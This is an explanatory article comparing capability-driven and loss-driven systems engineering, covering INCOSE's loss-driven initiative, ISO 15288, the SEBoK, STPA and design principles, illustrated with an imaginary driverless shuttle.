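# Loss-driven and capability-driven approaches to systems engineering and assurance

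## What does it mean to engineer for capability or against loss?

Systems engineering deals with how hardware, software, people and procedures combine to do something that none of them does alone. Capability-driven engineering bases requirements, design choices and tests on what the system should deliver to its users and owners. Loss-driven engineering bases them on the losses the system should not cause anyone, such as loss of life, property, data, reputation or the service itself. With either approach, someone has to decide whether the system is fit to use, and assurance is the work of giving that person sound reasons for the decision.

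Almost every project engineers both for capability and against loss. A bus maker, for example, designs a bus to carry passengers and fits brakes to prevent crashes. Projects differ in which set of requirements they write first and which requirements the designers hold fixed when the two sets conflict.

A small driverless shuttle is a convenient example, partly because real ones now carry passengers. Hamon (2026), in *Les navettes autonomes font leur entrée à Châteauroux*, describes two that the transport operator Keolis scheduled to start in the French town on 2 December 2026. Each holds eight passengers and runs on a 4.9 km line in ordinary traffic, with an attendant on board who can take over. The first passengers have since boarded, according to Motorionline's *Renault Mach2*. The example used here is a similar but imaginary shuttle that has no attendant and relies on a learned component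 to spot pedestrians. A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data (here, labelled pictures of streets) rather than from written rules.

### The basic terms

*Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (Ross, Winstead and McEvilley, 2022), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines a **system** as an arrangement of parts that together show a behaviour or meaning that the individual parts do not. People and procedures count as parts, so the shuttle system includes the remote supervisor and the maintenance schedule as well as the vehicle.

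In a 2020 article for *INSIGHT*, the magazine of the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), John Brtis and Michael McEvilley use nearly the same definition, but in theirs the parts jointly show capability. A **capability** is something the system enables its users or owners to do or obtain, and it is the reason for building the system. The shuttle's capability is getting people from the station to the pool and back.

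An **asset** is anything of value to a stakeholder (anyone with an interest in the system). Ross and colleagues sort assets into classes: physical property and infrastructure, people, data, intellectual property, and intangibles such as reputation and trust. They also count the system's own capability as an asset, so a shuttle that stops running is a loss too. This is one reason to ask whether either approach could be treated as part of the other.

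In the same guide, **loss** means having an asset taken away or destroyed, or failing to keep it in the desired state. Engineers judge a loss separately from its cause. A flat tyre strands the driver whether a nail, a kerb or a vandal caused it. Brtis and McEvilley define loss more broadly, as any reduction in the ability to satisfy stakeholders' needs, so even a late shuttle would count. The narrower definition is easier to use for comparing the two approaches.

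**Adversity** is anything that can contribute to a loss. Examples include an attacker, ice on the road, a supervisor's slip, and a harmful interaction between two parts that are each working as designed.

Engineers use the word **hazard** in two ways. Ross and colleagues, like Brtis and McEvilley, list hazards among the adversities, alongside threats and vulnerabilities. The stricter usage comes from System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that starts from losses and looks for inadequate control, whether or not any component has failed. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of environmental conditions. Its example is a nuclear plant releasing radioactive material. Whether anyone dies depends on the wind and the location of the nearest city. The plant's engineers control neither of these,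 but they do control the release.

In the strict sense, "the shuttle is heading for a person and can no longer stop in time" is a hazard, even if the person jumps clear. "The detector failed" is a possible cause of that hazard. "The shuttle is moving" is not a hazard, because a shuttle has to move to be useful. Leveson and Thomas rule out "aircraft in flight" for the same reason.

A **specialty area** is a branch of engineering devoted to one quality, such as safety, security, reliability or resilience. Brtis and McEvilley observe that safety engineers tend to focus on protecting human life and the environment, resilience and availability engineers focus on the system's capability, and security engineers will consider any asset. INCOSE has an initiative to unify the specialty areas, called loss-driven systems engineering (LDSE). SEBoK's *Loss-Driven Systems Engineering (glossary)* (2025)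 defines LDSE as one overarching process for all the qualities concerned with loss.

**Assurance is** justified confidence, based on evidence, that a claim about a system is true. An **assurance case** sets out the claim, the argument for it, the evidence and the assumptions so that others can audit them. Engineers call an assurance case for a safety claim a safety case. For the shuttle, the claim might be that it does not hit people on the crossing outside the station. The argument would be based on the distance at which the detector recognises people, the shuttle's speed and its brakes, with test results for each. One assumption might be that nobody parks a van beside the crossing, which an auditor should check on site.

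### One shuttle, two sets of requirements

Engineers who begin with capability ask the town what service it wants. If the town has two eight-seat shuttles and each takes 48 minutes for a round trip, they provide 2 × 8 × 60/48 = 20 seats an hour in each direction. The engineers then derive the rest of the specification from that capacity.

Engineers who begin with loss use a procedure like the one in the *STPA Handbook*. They list the stakeholders, ask what each one values, and turn each value into a loss. For a shuttle, the stakeholders include people who don't ride it, such as pedestrians, other drivers, and an ambulance crew stuck behind it when it stalls. Leveson and Thomas warn against naming components or causes at this stage, because starting the list with "brake failure" leads engineers to focus on the brakes.

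The two lists might start as follows, with invented figures.

| Starting point | Requirement | How the team would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Carry 20 passengers an hour in each direction | Run a day with full loads and count |
| Capability | Leave within two minutes of the timetable on 95% of departures | Compare a month of logs with the timetable |
| Capability | Run from 8:00 to 17:00, Monday to Saturday, in rain as well as sun | Record the hours in service |
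| Capability | Stop close enough to the kerb for a wheelchair to board | Measure the gap at every stop |
| Loss | Never strike a pedestrian | Hunt for conditions in which it would: low sun, dark clothes, a child behind a parked van |
| Loss | Never trap a passenger | Cut the power and have people of differing strength try to get out |
| Loss | Never let camera footage of passengers reach outsiders | Hire specialists to try to steal it |
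| Loss | Never block the road for more than ten minutes after a breakdown | Stall the shuttle at the worst junction and time the recovery |

The ten-minute rule is based on the assumption that breakdowns will happen. Ross and colleagues distinguish preventing a loss from limiting its extent, and a loss-driven specification normally needs both.

The two lists can contain very different requirements for the same doors. A capability requirement is that the doors open promptly at each stop so that passengers can board. For the loss side, *Anticipating Accidents through Reasoned Simulation* (2023) uses the example of an ordinary car, where the loss is death or injury. There are two hazards: a passenger might open a door while the car is moving, or might be unable to open one while the car is stationary, perhaps on fire. Inverting a hazard gives a constraint, a step that *Exploring Systems-Thinking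 Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) also describes. The two constraints here combine into the rule that the car is moving if and only if the doors are locked.

Engineers would not have derived that rule from a timetable. But it can't be applied unchanged to the shuttle, because it would unlock the doors at every red light, next to a lane of traffic. The shuttle's engineers have to add "a passenger steps out into moving vehicles" to their list of hazards and write a subtler rule, such as one requiring an emergency release that works whenever the shuttle is stationary.

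Door software that keeps the doors locked except at scheduled stops would pass every boarding test, but it would also trap people in a smoke-filled cabin between stops. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) argues that software typically contributes to losses this way, by doing exactly what its developers intended when that intention was wrong for the system around it. If she is right, testing software against its requirements can't be enough, because the mistake is in the requirements.

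The first question also changes what the team wants from the pedestrian detector. Such a detector usually gives each shape a score, and engineers choose the score above which the shuttle brakes. A low threshold makes the shuttle stop for carrier bags and miss its slots, while raising it keeps the shuttle on time but causes the detector to overlook more people. A team working from the timetable will notice the needless stops first because they appear in the logs every day, whereas a team working from the losses will start with the overlooked people and have to search for those cases.

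The two approaches also differ in when a project is finished. A month of logs can establish whether the shuttle was punctual that month, but a month without a collision doesn't establish whether it will hit someone. Ross and colleagues make the same point about security: observation can show that a system is insecure, but it can't justify declaring an arbitrary system secure. They instead look for a judgement that the system is *adequately* secure, meaning that it reaches a minimum tolerable level and that any further improvement would require a disproportionate sacrifice of money, time or performance. A capability-driven project can therefore finish when the measurements meet the targets, while a loss-driven one finishes when the people responsible accept an argument, which they may have to reopen if the route changes or the town builds a school beside it.

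Published figures for real shuttles mostly measure capability. At Tallinn Airport, eight-passenger shuttles carry maintenance staff between hangars with no operator on board, each under its own remote supervisor. AviationPros' *Autonomous Shuttles Begin Driverless Airside Operations at Tallinn Airport* gives two of the developer's figures for the service, about 1,000 km a week and an average autonomy rate of 99.9%. Both are useful to know about a transport service, but neither measures how close a shuttle has come to hitting anybody. The regulators who authorised the company to remove its onboard operators in August 2026 presumably wanted other evidence too.

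### Two words with a second meaning in AI

"Loss" has a different meaning in machine learning, where it is a number that measures how far a model's outputs are from the right answers. Training adjusts the model to reduce that number. With the common cross-entropy loss, a detector that gives a real pedestrian a probability of only 0.1 adds −ln(0.1), or about 2.3, to the total. Unless the developers weight the examples, it adds the same 2.3 whether the pedestrian is on the far pavement or two metres in front of the bumper. In the engineering sense, only the mistake about the pedestrian in front of the bumper is likely to cause a loss. A detector can therefore have a very low training loss and still make a few fatal errors.

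"Capability" causes more trouble because it has two almost opposite meanings. In systems engineering, a capability is a benefit, and customers pay for more of it. People who write AI policy often use the word for an ability they are worried about, such as helping someone build a weapon or break into computer networks. The full term is **dangerous capability**, which means an ability of an AI model that could cause serious harm, whether someone uses the model to do so or the model acts on its own. The adjective matters because the same ability can be both beneficial and dangerous. For example, a model that can find flaws in software could help a company fix them or help a criminal exploit them.

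### Which one organises the work

The people who promote loss-driven engineering see it as a complement to the capability-based approach, not a replacement. William Miller, the editor of INCOSE's magazine, described it that way when he introduced the 2020 issue on the subject. Real projects mix the two. *WATonoBus* (2023), a paper on an all-weather autonomous shuttle, describes a module that scans up to 20 metres ahead for parked vehicles, pedestrians and bollards before the shuttle pulls in at a stop. The check helps the shuttle stop punctually and accurately, and it also keeps the shuttle from hitting things. The same team used STPA and a form of fault tree analysis, which traces an unwanted event back to the combinations of faults that could produce it, to set safety goals for the area where the shuttle runs.

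The order of work still matters, as a shuttle's stopping distance shows. A shuttle travelling at speed *v* that takes time *t* to react and then brakes at a rate *a* needs a distance of *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. Suppose it reacts in half a second and brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, because passengers may be standing. It then needs 5 + 25 = 30 metres to stop from 10 metres per second (36 km/h), and 4 + 16 = 20 metres from 8 metres per second (about 29 km/h).

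Suppose the detector picks people out reliably only up to 20 metres away. A team that starts from losses takes that range as given, caps the speed at 29 km/h wherever people might step out, and sets the timetable accordingly. A team that starts from a timetable built on 36 km/h needs reliable detection at 30 metres, 10 metres more than the detector provides. It can reasonably buy a better detector, brake harder or revise the timetable. But it could also start looking for reasons why pedestrians seldom step out at that distance.

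Leveson thinks that last temptation is strong. She developed the theory behind STPA and so has a stake in the argument, but the mechanism she describes is plausible. Changing requirements late in a project is extremely expensive and can make it fail, so the pressure not to find a serious problem grows as the design nears completion, and the assurance work becomes a formality. Her example is the Royal Air Force Nimrod that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. By her account, the accident report concluded that the people doing the assurance had concentrated on showing that the aircraft was safe, when they should have been looking for design features that might make it unsafe.

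## How do the standard reference works treat the two?

The process a team follows partly determines whether it looks for possible losses early or late. Many organisations adapt their processes from an international standard, a handbook and an online guide that share much of their content.

*Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2023), which engineers call ISO 15288, covers the processes that take a system from first idea to disposal. Of the 30 processes in the current edition, two deal with buying and supplying, six with the organisation behind the project, eight with technical management such as planning and risk, and 14 with the technical work itself. A company can adopt the whole set or pick the processes it needs, and a customer can write them into a supplier's contract.

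The INCOSE Systems Engineering Handbook explains how to carry out those processes. The revision history in INCOSE (2023) begins with a 1994 draft by members from defence and aerospace companies, including Lockheed, TRW and Northrop Grumman. The fifth edition came out in July 2023. INCOSE's *How to Use This Handbook* refers readers to the Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge (SEBoK) for fuller coverage of many topics.

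The SEBoK is a free website that summarises what the field knows and directs readers to the literature. More than 75 authors wrote the original articles, according to SEBoK's *Acknowledgements and Release History*, and the US Department of Defense helped pay for the work. The first full version appeared in 2012. INCOSE, the IEEE Systems Council and the Systems Engineering Research Center now look after it.

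### Why critics call them capability-driven

In their 2020 article, Brtis and McEvilley describe all three works as "largely capability-driven". They find this unsurprising, since a system is defined by its capability. They object that the works offer a complete, integrated method for delivering capability but treat each loss specialty largely in isolation. They do not say that the works leave out safety or security.

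Brtis leads INCOSE's loss-driven initiative, so he is not a neutral critic, but he is also a contributor. He repeats the criticism in *A Framework for Viewing Quality Attributes from the Lens of Loss*, on the SEBoK's website. That version names the Handbook and ISO 15288 but not the SEBoK.

ISO 15288 partly supports him. Its introduction emphasises defining stakeholders' needs for "the required functionality" early in development, and the ultimate goal is customer satisfaction. None of the standard's 30 processes has safety, security or resilience in its name.

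ISO 15288 also addresses loss through its treatment of stakeholders and risk. Its examples of stakeholders include people whom the system affects negatively, so a pedestrian in front of the shuttle counts. The standard includes a risk management process, but it defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, so a danger to pedestrians becomes a risk to manage only once somebody has made their safety an objective. A note to the definition mentions health and safety goals as one kind of objective, but the team still has to include them among its own objectives.

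Defence planners did much to spread the word "capability". In 2001 the Pentagon announced that it would plan less around particular enemies and more around the abilities its forces would need against many possible ones, an approach called capability-based planning. In 2003 it set up a requirements process on that basis, the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS). A military service or command identified a gap in what its forces could do, and a council of senior officers reviewed the case for filling it. The process treated possible losses as attributes of the capability. Under its later rules, sponsors were asked to address how well a system would survive attack and protect the people using it.

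In August 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Pentagon to dismantle the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS). They told the Joint Requirements Oversight Council to stop validating the individual services' requirements and to rank the most pressing operational problems instead. The reform changes who approves a requirement and is meant to speed up the process, but requirements still start from something the forces need to be able to do. The memorandum's title includes the words "Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities".

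Capability-based planning can't be the whole origin of capability-driven engineering, because the first draft of the Handbook is seven years older than the 2001 announcement. That draft presumably already started from what the customer wanted the system to do. The planners gave engineers a word for this approach, and the Pentagon's size as a customer probably helped the word spread.

### Endler's diagnosis

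David Endler, a consultant who was then INCOSE's technical director, examined the three works more closely in an article for the same 2020 issue. INCOSE reprinted it in February 2026.

Endler begins by noting that mechanical, electrical and software engineers usually work on one project at a time, whereas safety and reliability specialists often divide their time among several and so are less attached to the team. The specialists' requirements also tend to conflict with the budget or with the functions everyone else is trying to deliver.

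Endler then looks at what these engineers read. In the Handbook's fourth edition (2015), the technical processes were in chapter 4 and the loss specialties in chapter 10. The SEBoK had requirements and architecture in Part 3 and the loss specialties in Part 6, under the title "Related Disciplines". The 2015 edition of ISO 15288 mentioned loss in its clauses on stakeholder needs and system requirements. It referred readers to other standards for functional safety and ergonomics, but not for reliability, availability or maintainability. Endler thought an annex made things worse by presenting specialty engineering as a separate view of the processes.

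Endler also interviewed engineers from the traditional disciplines. They found the process descriptions helpful, so they concentrated on functions and performance and easily overlooked the rest. He doesn't say how many interviews he did, so the interviews are better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is.

The diagrams confused people further. The SEBoK's diagram for integrating the specialties shows a design going through three filters, with some arrows whose meaning the reader has to guess. A diagram in the Handbook has even more of them. Endler describes a reader who starts at the upper right, moves to a list of questions at the upper left and gets lost in "the arrow wilderness". A "fundamental equation of sustainment", A₀ = R × M + S, appears among the arrows, and he thinks nobody could understand it without looking up the source.

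The Handbook example is a little unfair, because the diagram is about affordability, and a bad picture of cost analysis doesn't show that the Handbook neglected safety. The SEBoK diagram is better evidence, though for a reason Endler doesn't give. It puts structures, electronics and aerodynamics in the first filter and safety, reliability and human factors in the second, so specialists in the second group review a concept that other people have already shaped.

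For contrast, Endler turns to ARP4754A, a set of guidelines from the engineering society SAE International for developing civil aircraft. (SAE has since issued a revision, ARP4754B.) Its diagram has safety assessment in one column and system development in the other, and results pass between them throughout the project:

1. The designers define what the aircraft has to do. The safety assessors work out how each function could fail and how serious the effects would be, and they return safety requirements.
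2. The designers divide the functions among the aircraft's systems, and the assessors repeat the exercise for each system.
3. The designers propose an architecture, and the assessors return requirements that it has to meet. They also look for single causes that could disable several parts at once, and specify which parts to keep separate.
4. The designers build and integrate the system. The assessors examine the result before anyone treats development as complete and ready for certification.

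Suppose the designers list "slow the aircraft on the runway" as a function. The assessors ask what would happen if the crew lost that function without warning just after landing. They might then require two independent ways of braking before anyone designs the brakes. In the SEBoK's sequence of filters, they would comment on brakes the designers had already chosen.

ARP4754A is limited too, because it covers only safety. MIL-HDBK-338B, a US military handbook on reliability, also explains how its specialty fits into systems engineering, but it covers only reliability. A project that followed each specialty's own standard would have several process diagrams and would still have to fit them together.

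### One diagram that everybody agrees on

Endler's remedy is a single diagram for the whole team, taken from ISO 26702, the 2007 international edition of IEEE 1220. INCOSE used an interim version of IEEE 1220 as one of the two bases for its 1998 Handbook, so the material is familiar to traditional systems engineers.

The main column of the diagram runs from requirements analysis to functional analysis and then to synthesis, where the engineers choose a physical design, with a check after each step. Boxes beside the column show the trade studies and assessments that inform these steps. Endler rewrites the boxes to include safety, reliability or whatever else the project has to analyse. If a traditional engineer objects, Endler can cite the clause in ISO 26702 that requires trade studies to consider system safety as well as life-cycle cost.

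The lead systems engineer then holds a workshop to adapt the diagram to the project. The groups agree on the results each will produce and on where to place the arrows between the columns. On the imaginary shuttle project, one arrow would represent the detector's tested range being passed to the safety engineers, and another would represent their speed limit being passed back to whoever writes the timetable. This would show the detector team how rigorous its range tests have to be, since another group's calculation depends on them.

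The team puts the finished diagram under configuration control, so nobody can change it without formal approval. Endler has found it very effective to hang the diagram in the offices as a large poster.

The idea takes little effort to try. Endler's evidence for it is his own experience on several industrial projects, and he does not compare them with projects that did not use the diagram. He also says that the root cause of the trouble was always a lack of understanding. This fits poorly with his point about staffing, because a workshop does not give more time to a safety engineer who has only one day a week for the project.

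### How the loss specialties began to organise

Endler wanted to connect the loss specialists with everyone else. LDSE came from an attempt to connect them with one another.

The loss-driven approach began at MITRE, a non-profit organisation that works for the US government. In 2017 and 2018, engineers there were improving a customer's processes for resilience, security and safety when they noticed how much the three had in common. INCOSE's working groups on resilience and security were investigating the same overlap. Brtis and McEvilley, who led both efforts, found that specialists' views of their own fields varied so much that nobody could draw exact borders between the fields. The two men decided the borders did not matter as long as a project met all its resilience, safety and security objectives.

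INCOSE devoted the December 2020 issue of its magazine to loss-driven systems engineering (LDSE). The SEBoK added an article in version 2.7, dated 31 October 2022 (SEBoK, 2022), and an update followed in November 2023 (SEBoK, 2023). By then, the fifth edition of the INCOSE Handbook also had a section on LDSE.

The dates of the early meetings are less certain, even though Brtis wrote or co-wrote every account of them. In his introduction to the 2020 issue, he places the exploratory meeting at INCOSE's 2018 International Workshop. Brtis and Cureton (2022), in *The Value of Loss-Driven Systems Engineering (LDSE)*, give a timeline in which INCOSE approved the initiative at the 2019 workshop and held the exploratory meeting at that year's symposium. In his SEBoK article, Brtis places the first discussion at the "17th" symposium and the exploratory meeting at the "18th". Those numbers can't be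 right, because INCOSE held its 26th annual symposium in 2016, so the 17th took place in 2007, a decade before the work at MITRE. He probably meant the symposia of 2017 and 2018.

The 2022 timeline is the most believable because it is the most detailed and fits the July 2019 call for papers for the special issue. The SEBoK article also dates that issue to December 2021, a year too late, although its reference list has the correct year.

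### What changed in 2023

The 2026 reprint of Endler's article refers to the 2015 editions of ISO 15288 and the Handbook, although new editions of both came out in 2023. Endler is one of the seven editors of INCOSE's *Systems engineering handbook* (2023).

The Handbook has changed more visibly than the standard. INCOSE moved the specialties from chapter 10 to chapter 3, directly after the processes. INCOSE's *Life Cycle Analyses and Methods* replaces the term "specialty engineering" with "quality characteristics" and says that the approaches apply throughout the life cycle. It also says that safety, security and resilience may generate functional requirements (things the system has to do), such as the shuttle's emergency door release. The LDSE section comes last among the characteristics, out of alphabetical order.

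The new edition of ISO 15288 has a clause of about a page called "Assurance and quality characteristics", followed by some 70 pages of processes. The annex that Endler disliked is gone. Brtis and McEvilley had identified six processes that needed more about loss. The new edition's foreword mentions improvements to three of them (mission analysis, architecture definition and risk management) but gives no indication that loss was the reason.

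The SEBoK has changed least. When version 2.13 came out in November 2025, its editors were still updating articles to match the 2023 editions of the other two works. Singam's *Related Disciplines* keeps quality attributes in Part 6, among fields commonly regarded as separate from systems engineering. *Systems Engineering and Quality Attributes*, by Pyster, Olwell and colleagues, reports that opinion is divided on whether safety and security engineering belong to systems engineering. It still describes the three filters, a few paragraphs after citing an earlier paper by Endler on integrating the specialties.

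Some individual articles have gone further. In *System Security*, Winstead, Chan and Willett define security as freedom from conditions that may lead to a loss of assets, and they count the system's capability as an asset.

If "neglect" means leaving loss out, the charge no longer fits the Handbook, and it was always an exaggeration for ISO 15288. The milder charge, that the works keep loss apart from the core processes, still holds for all three. Keeping it apart is defensible, because safety is relevant to most of the 30 processes and repeating it in every chapter would be tedious. It matters, though, whether the chapter on architecture instructs engineers to bring in the safety specialists at that point, as ARP4754A's diagram does for aircraft.

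The new name also has a drawback. Brtis and Cureton, working from a draft of the 2023 standard, complain that "quality characteristic" conveys little beyond a connection with some requirement. The Handbook now lists safety under that heading with affordability and manufacturability. If a team removed the shuttle's second braking circuit to make the shuttle cheaper and easier to assemble, it would improve two quality characteristics at the expense of a third, and the label alone would give it no reason to treat the circuit differently from any other trade-off. Brtis and Cureton want a narrower category for the characteristics concerned with loss.

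## What does loss-driven systems engineering ask engineers to do?

INCOSE's loss-driven systems engineering (LDSE) initiative asks teams to consider losses from the start of a project and to have specialists in safety, security, resilience and related fields do much of that work together. A team could make either change without the other, for instance by starting early but having its specialists work separately, so evidence for one change isn't automatically evidence for both.

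Brtis and McEvilley's 2020 article is still the fullest account of the method. Other articles in the same magazine issue added principles, a worked example and advice on organising teams.

### Five attributes

Brtis and McEvilley define each specialty's scope by five attributes: the assets, losses, adversities, and coping techniques it covers, and the aspects of the system and its surroundings that its specialists examine.

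Each attribute has a range of possible values. Losses range from the destruction of an asset to the copying of a secret, which the owner still has but no longer has alone. Adversities include storms, human error, side effects and staff shortages. Engineers use coping techniques such as redundancy, layered defences and monitoring to prevent a loss, limit it or recover from it. The system considered also varies, since some specialists look only at a system's information technology and others work only on critical infrastructure.

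Brtis and McEvilley don't fill in all five attributes for each specialty. The table below fills them in for three specialties, based on their remarks, an article by Keith Willett in the same issue, and the definitions in Span's 2025 doctoral dissertation, *Eliciting Cybersecurity Goals for Cyber-Physical System Conceptual Design*. The last row is the least certain, because definitions seldom mention it.

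| Attribute | Safety | Security | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | Human life and health, the environment, often equipment and property | Anything of value, including data and reputation | The system's capability |
| Losses | Death, injury, illness, physical damage | All of these, plus theft, disclosure and tampering | A service that stops or gets worse |
| Adversities | Mainly accidents | Mainly attacks | Anything that disrupts the service |
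| Coping techniques | Remove the hazard, or fail into a safe state | Restrict access, and trace actions to people | Provide a second way to do a critical task, and recover after disruption |
| Aspects of the system | The system, its operators and the people nearby | Traditionally data and the computers that hold it | The functions that have to continue and whatever they depend on |

The boundaries between fields such as safety and security are partly a matter of habit. Span's definition of security includes everything in his definition of safety and adds data and capability. In practice, the two differ mostly in the adversity they address. Willett points out that people think of a seatbelt as safety and a door lock as security, although both protect whoever is in the car.

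To unify the specialties, Brtis and McEvilley combine the values in each row and ask the project to cover the whole range. Suppose the shuttle's camera can't see. The safety engineer worries about low sun, the resilience engineer about mud, and the security engineer about a vandal with paint. If they work separately, they may analyse the same problem three times and write three different requirements. Together they could write one scenario, in which the shuttle keeps moving when its camera can't see, and one requirement, that the shuttle slows to walking pace when the picture deteriorates. The security engineer would still add that the new rule lets a vandal slow the service to walking pace whenever he likes.

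A common vocabulary is harder to achieve than this example suggests. Brtis and McEvilley treat the specialties as one family whose members differ in scope. Willett instead sorts them into levels: reliability and survivability are objectives, resilience and risk management are methods for reaching them, and safety and security supply the products and services that the methods use. Both schemes appeared in the issue that launched the initiative. *An Ontological Metamodel for Cyber-Physical System Safety, Security, and Resilience Coengineering* (2020) organizes those three specialties around unacceptable losses, which makes a third scheme.

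### Additions to six processes

In 2019 Brtis and McEvilley went through INCOSE's Handbook and ISO 15288 to see what a team would need to add for resilience. Most of the gaps were in the early processes. Their 2020 article extends the additions to cover loss in general and includes accompanying changes to the system model.

Many teams now record a design as a set of linked diagrams and data, often in a notation called SysML. An actor in SysML is a person or thing outside the system that interacts with it, such as a passenger. A use case is something the system does with or for an actor, such as taking the passenger to the pool. Brtis and McEvilley add adversities and losses to the same diagrams.

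| Process | What the team adds | What goes into the model |
|---|---|---|
| Business or mission analysis | The adversities in which the system has to work, the losses stakeholders would accept, and a comparison of possible solutions on both | Adversities as actors; loss scenarios as use cases |
| Stakeholder needs and requirements | Stakeholders who understand the adversities, and a list of reduced modes that would still be useful | Diagrams of how actors and parts interact in each loss scenario, and in what order |
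| System requirements | Requirements for managing loss, considered together with reliability and similar qualities | Activity diagrams of the system's states and the adversities during a scenario |
| Architecture definition | Mature, validated loss requirements before anyone selects an architecture | State models, with the events and signals that pass between parts |
| Design definition | Designers who know techniques for managing loss | The chosen design features and their locations |
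| Risk management | A plan for coordinating risk work with loss work | No separate artefact |

For the shuttle, fog would appear in the first diagram as an actor, next to the passenger, and "Fog thickens between two stops" would be a use case. The town might say that a service at walking pace would still be useful, but that passengers mustn't be stranded on a dark road. The engineers would then draw the sequence in which the camera loses contrast, the controller slows the shuttle, and the remote supervisor gets an alert. A state model would show the shuttle moving from "normal" to "slow" to "stopped". If nobody had decided what returns it from "slow" to "normal", a reviewer could see the missing arrow, which they would have no reason to look for in a model that contains only intended uses.

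The most consequential addition is probably to consider loss requirements before selecting an architecture. Brtis and McEvilley report from experience that these requirements can rule out many designs, so a team that selects its architecture first may have to abandon it. For example, a second, independent braking circuit needs space, power and wiring, which are much easier to add to a drawing than to a finished chassis.

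Representing adversities as actors doesn't always work. An actor is outside the system, but Brtis and McEvilley's own list of adversities includes faults and side effects inside it. It would be odd, for example, to draw a corroded connector in the shuttle as an actor. Span had related trouble with a standard SysML extension for risk analysis. The extension classifies both hazards and losses as "situations" and allows only the link "relevant to" between them, although the engineer needs to record that a hazard leads to a loss. Span made up his own symbols for his second worked example.

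The wording of the additions also shows that they came from work on resilience. The advice on architecture is to consider "loss management" together with the other qualities, but the matching advice on design still uses the word "resilience". Brtis and McEvilley appear to have generalised the wording without working out the additions again for safety or security. They ask teams to identify adversities but give no procedure for finding them or for deciding when the list is long enough, whereas STPA provides more of a procedure.

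### Eight principles from three literatures

Mark Winstead, a security engineer at MITRE, looked for principles that all the loss specialties could accept. He took his criteria from Michael Watson's set of principles for systems engineering as a whole. A principle had to apply to every type of system and every stage of a system's life, have support in the literature, and not be a how-to instruction.

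Winstead began with safety and kept ten principles from a 2008 article by Möller and Hansson. Some overlapped, such as designing a system to fail safely and ensuring that no single failure brings it down, so he merged the ten into four. He then turned to the 32 security principles in the 2016 edition of the NIST guide and kept ten. Seven matched a safety principle he already had, and the other three were new. For resilience, he used a paper by Jackson and Ferris that listed 14 principles, most of them about architecture and design. Only two passed the test, and he already had one of them, simplicity, from security.

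The result was eight candidates:

1. Minimise hazards.
2. Control the hazards that remain, and make sure the system moves only between known, acceptable states.
3. Use proven methods, solutions and materials where they make the system trustworthy enough.
4. Enable people to prevent, limit and recover from losses.
5. Look for the simplest solution.
6. Build systems that can change without becoming more prone to loss.
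7. Make every action traceable to whoever is responsible for it.
8. Provide more than one way to perform any critical task.

The seven matches out of ten are the most concrete evidence of overlap in the founding articles. But Winstead did the matching alone, and some of it is loose. He puts "least privilege", the rule that each component gets only the permissions it needs, under minimising hazards, a principle broad enough to cover almost any precaution. Some principles also conflict, and Winstead doesn't rank them. For example, a second braking circuit follows the eighth principle by giving the shuttle another way to stop, but goes against the fifth by adding parts.

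He also suggests changes to Watson's set. One is that engineers should test a system under simulated adversity, because "blue sky" testing can't show that it will cope with a difficult environment. For the shuttle, that would mean tests in fog, with a muddy lens, and with someone deliberately interfering.

Winstead concludes that a project still needs all the specialties, even though they share principles. Everyone can help to minimise hazards, but finding the causes of a particular hazard takes specialist knowledge. If the shuttle's brakes don't respond, a reliability engineer knows how corroded connectors could cause the failure, and a security engineer knows how someone could cause it by forging a message on the vehicle's network. They could collect much of their information in the same interviews and still write different requirements from it. Winstead examined only three specialties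 in detail, so his conclusion about the rest is a judgement.

Winstead presented his list of eight principles as the start of a discussion and recommended a workshop to settle it. In 2022, Brtis and Cureton still had "Expand on Winstead's LDSE principles" among their next steps. Brtis still describes all eight as candidates in the May 2025 version of his SEBoK article.

### Principles for the design itself

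Because Winstead's criteria excluded how-to instructions, his eight principles give designers little concrete guidance. In 2021 he and two MITRE colleagues, Hild and McEvilley, published a more practical set for cyber-physical systems, in which computers control physical equipment. Brtis describes 18 of their principles in a sentence each. Many are variations on limiting access, but the following five are quite different.

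*Loss margins* means operating well short of the point at which a loss occurs. The shuttle's cap of 29 km/h leaves no margin, because at that speed the shuttle needs all 20 metres of its detection range to stop. At 7 metres per second (about 25 km/h) it needs 15.75 metres (3.5 to react and 12.25 to brake), which leaves a little over 4 metres. It could take an extra 0.6 seconds to react and still stop in time. The principle doesn't specify how large the margin should be, which depends on how much the detector's range and the reaction time vary.

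*Commensurate protection* means protecting each part according to the worst effect its failure could have. The brake controller needs far more protection than the screen that shows the next stop. But the protection a part needs also depends on how it is connected to other parts. If an intruder can reach the brakes through the screen, the screen needs strong protection too, and putting it on a separate network may be cheaper.

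Under *protective failure*, the failure of a part should neither cause an unacceptable loss nor start another loss scenario. An engineer might make the shuttle brake hard whenever its detector fails. That protects pedestrians, but it could throw a standing passenger to the floor or leave the shuttle stopped across a railway line. The designers therefore have to consider what could happen after the failure, including the effects of the braking itself.

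*Diversity* means providing a function in different ways, whereas redundancy means duplicating it. Two identical cameras are redundant, so if one breaks the other can take over, but low sun will dazzle both. A camera and a radar are less likely to fail for the same reason, although the team then has two kinds of equipment to test and maintain.

*Distributed privilege* requires several authorised people or parts to act together before an operation can proceed. The operator might require two supervisors to agree before anyone overrides the pedestrian detector remotely. The same rule would be unsafe for the emergency door release, because a passenger in a smoke-filled cabin can't wait for a second person's approval. Engineers therefore have to apply the principles to particular losses rather than treat them as a checklist.

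### A lifeboat for a space station

Kenneth Cureton opens his article by asking how LDSE differs from well-structured systems engineering. He answers with a thought experiment about a vehicle that carries a crew to a space station, stays docked for about 90 days and brings the same crew home. He goes through 15 activities, from moving the vehicle to the launch site to disposing of or refurbishing it, and names the main adversities and possible harms for each, then adds two emergencies.

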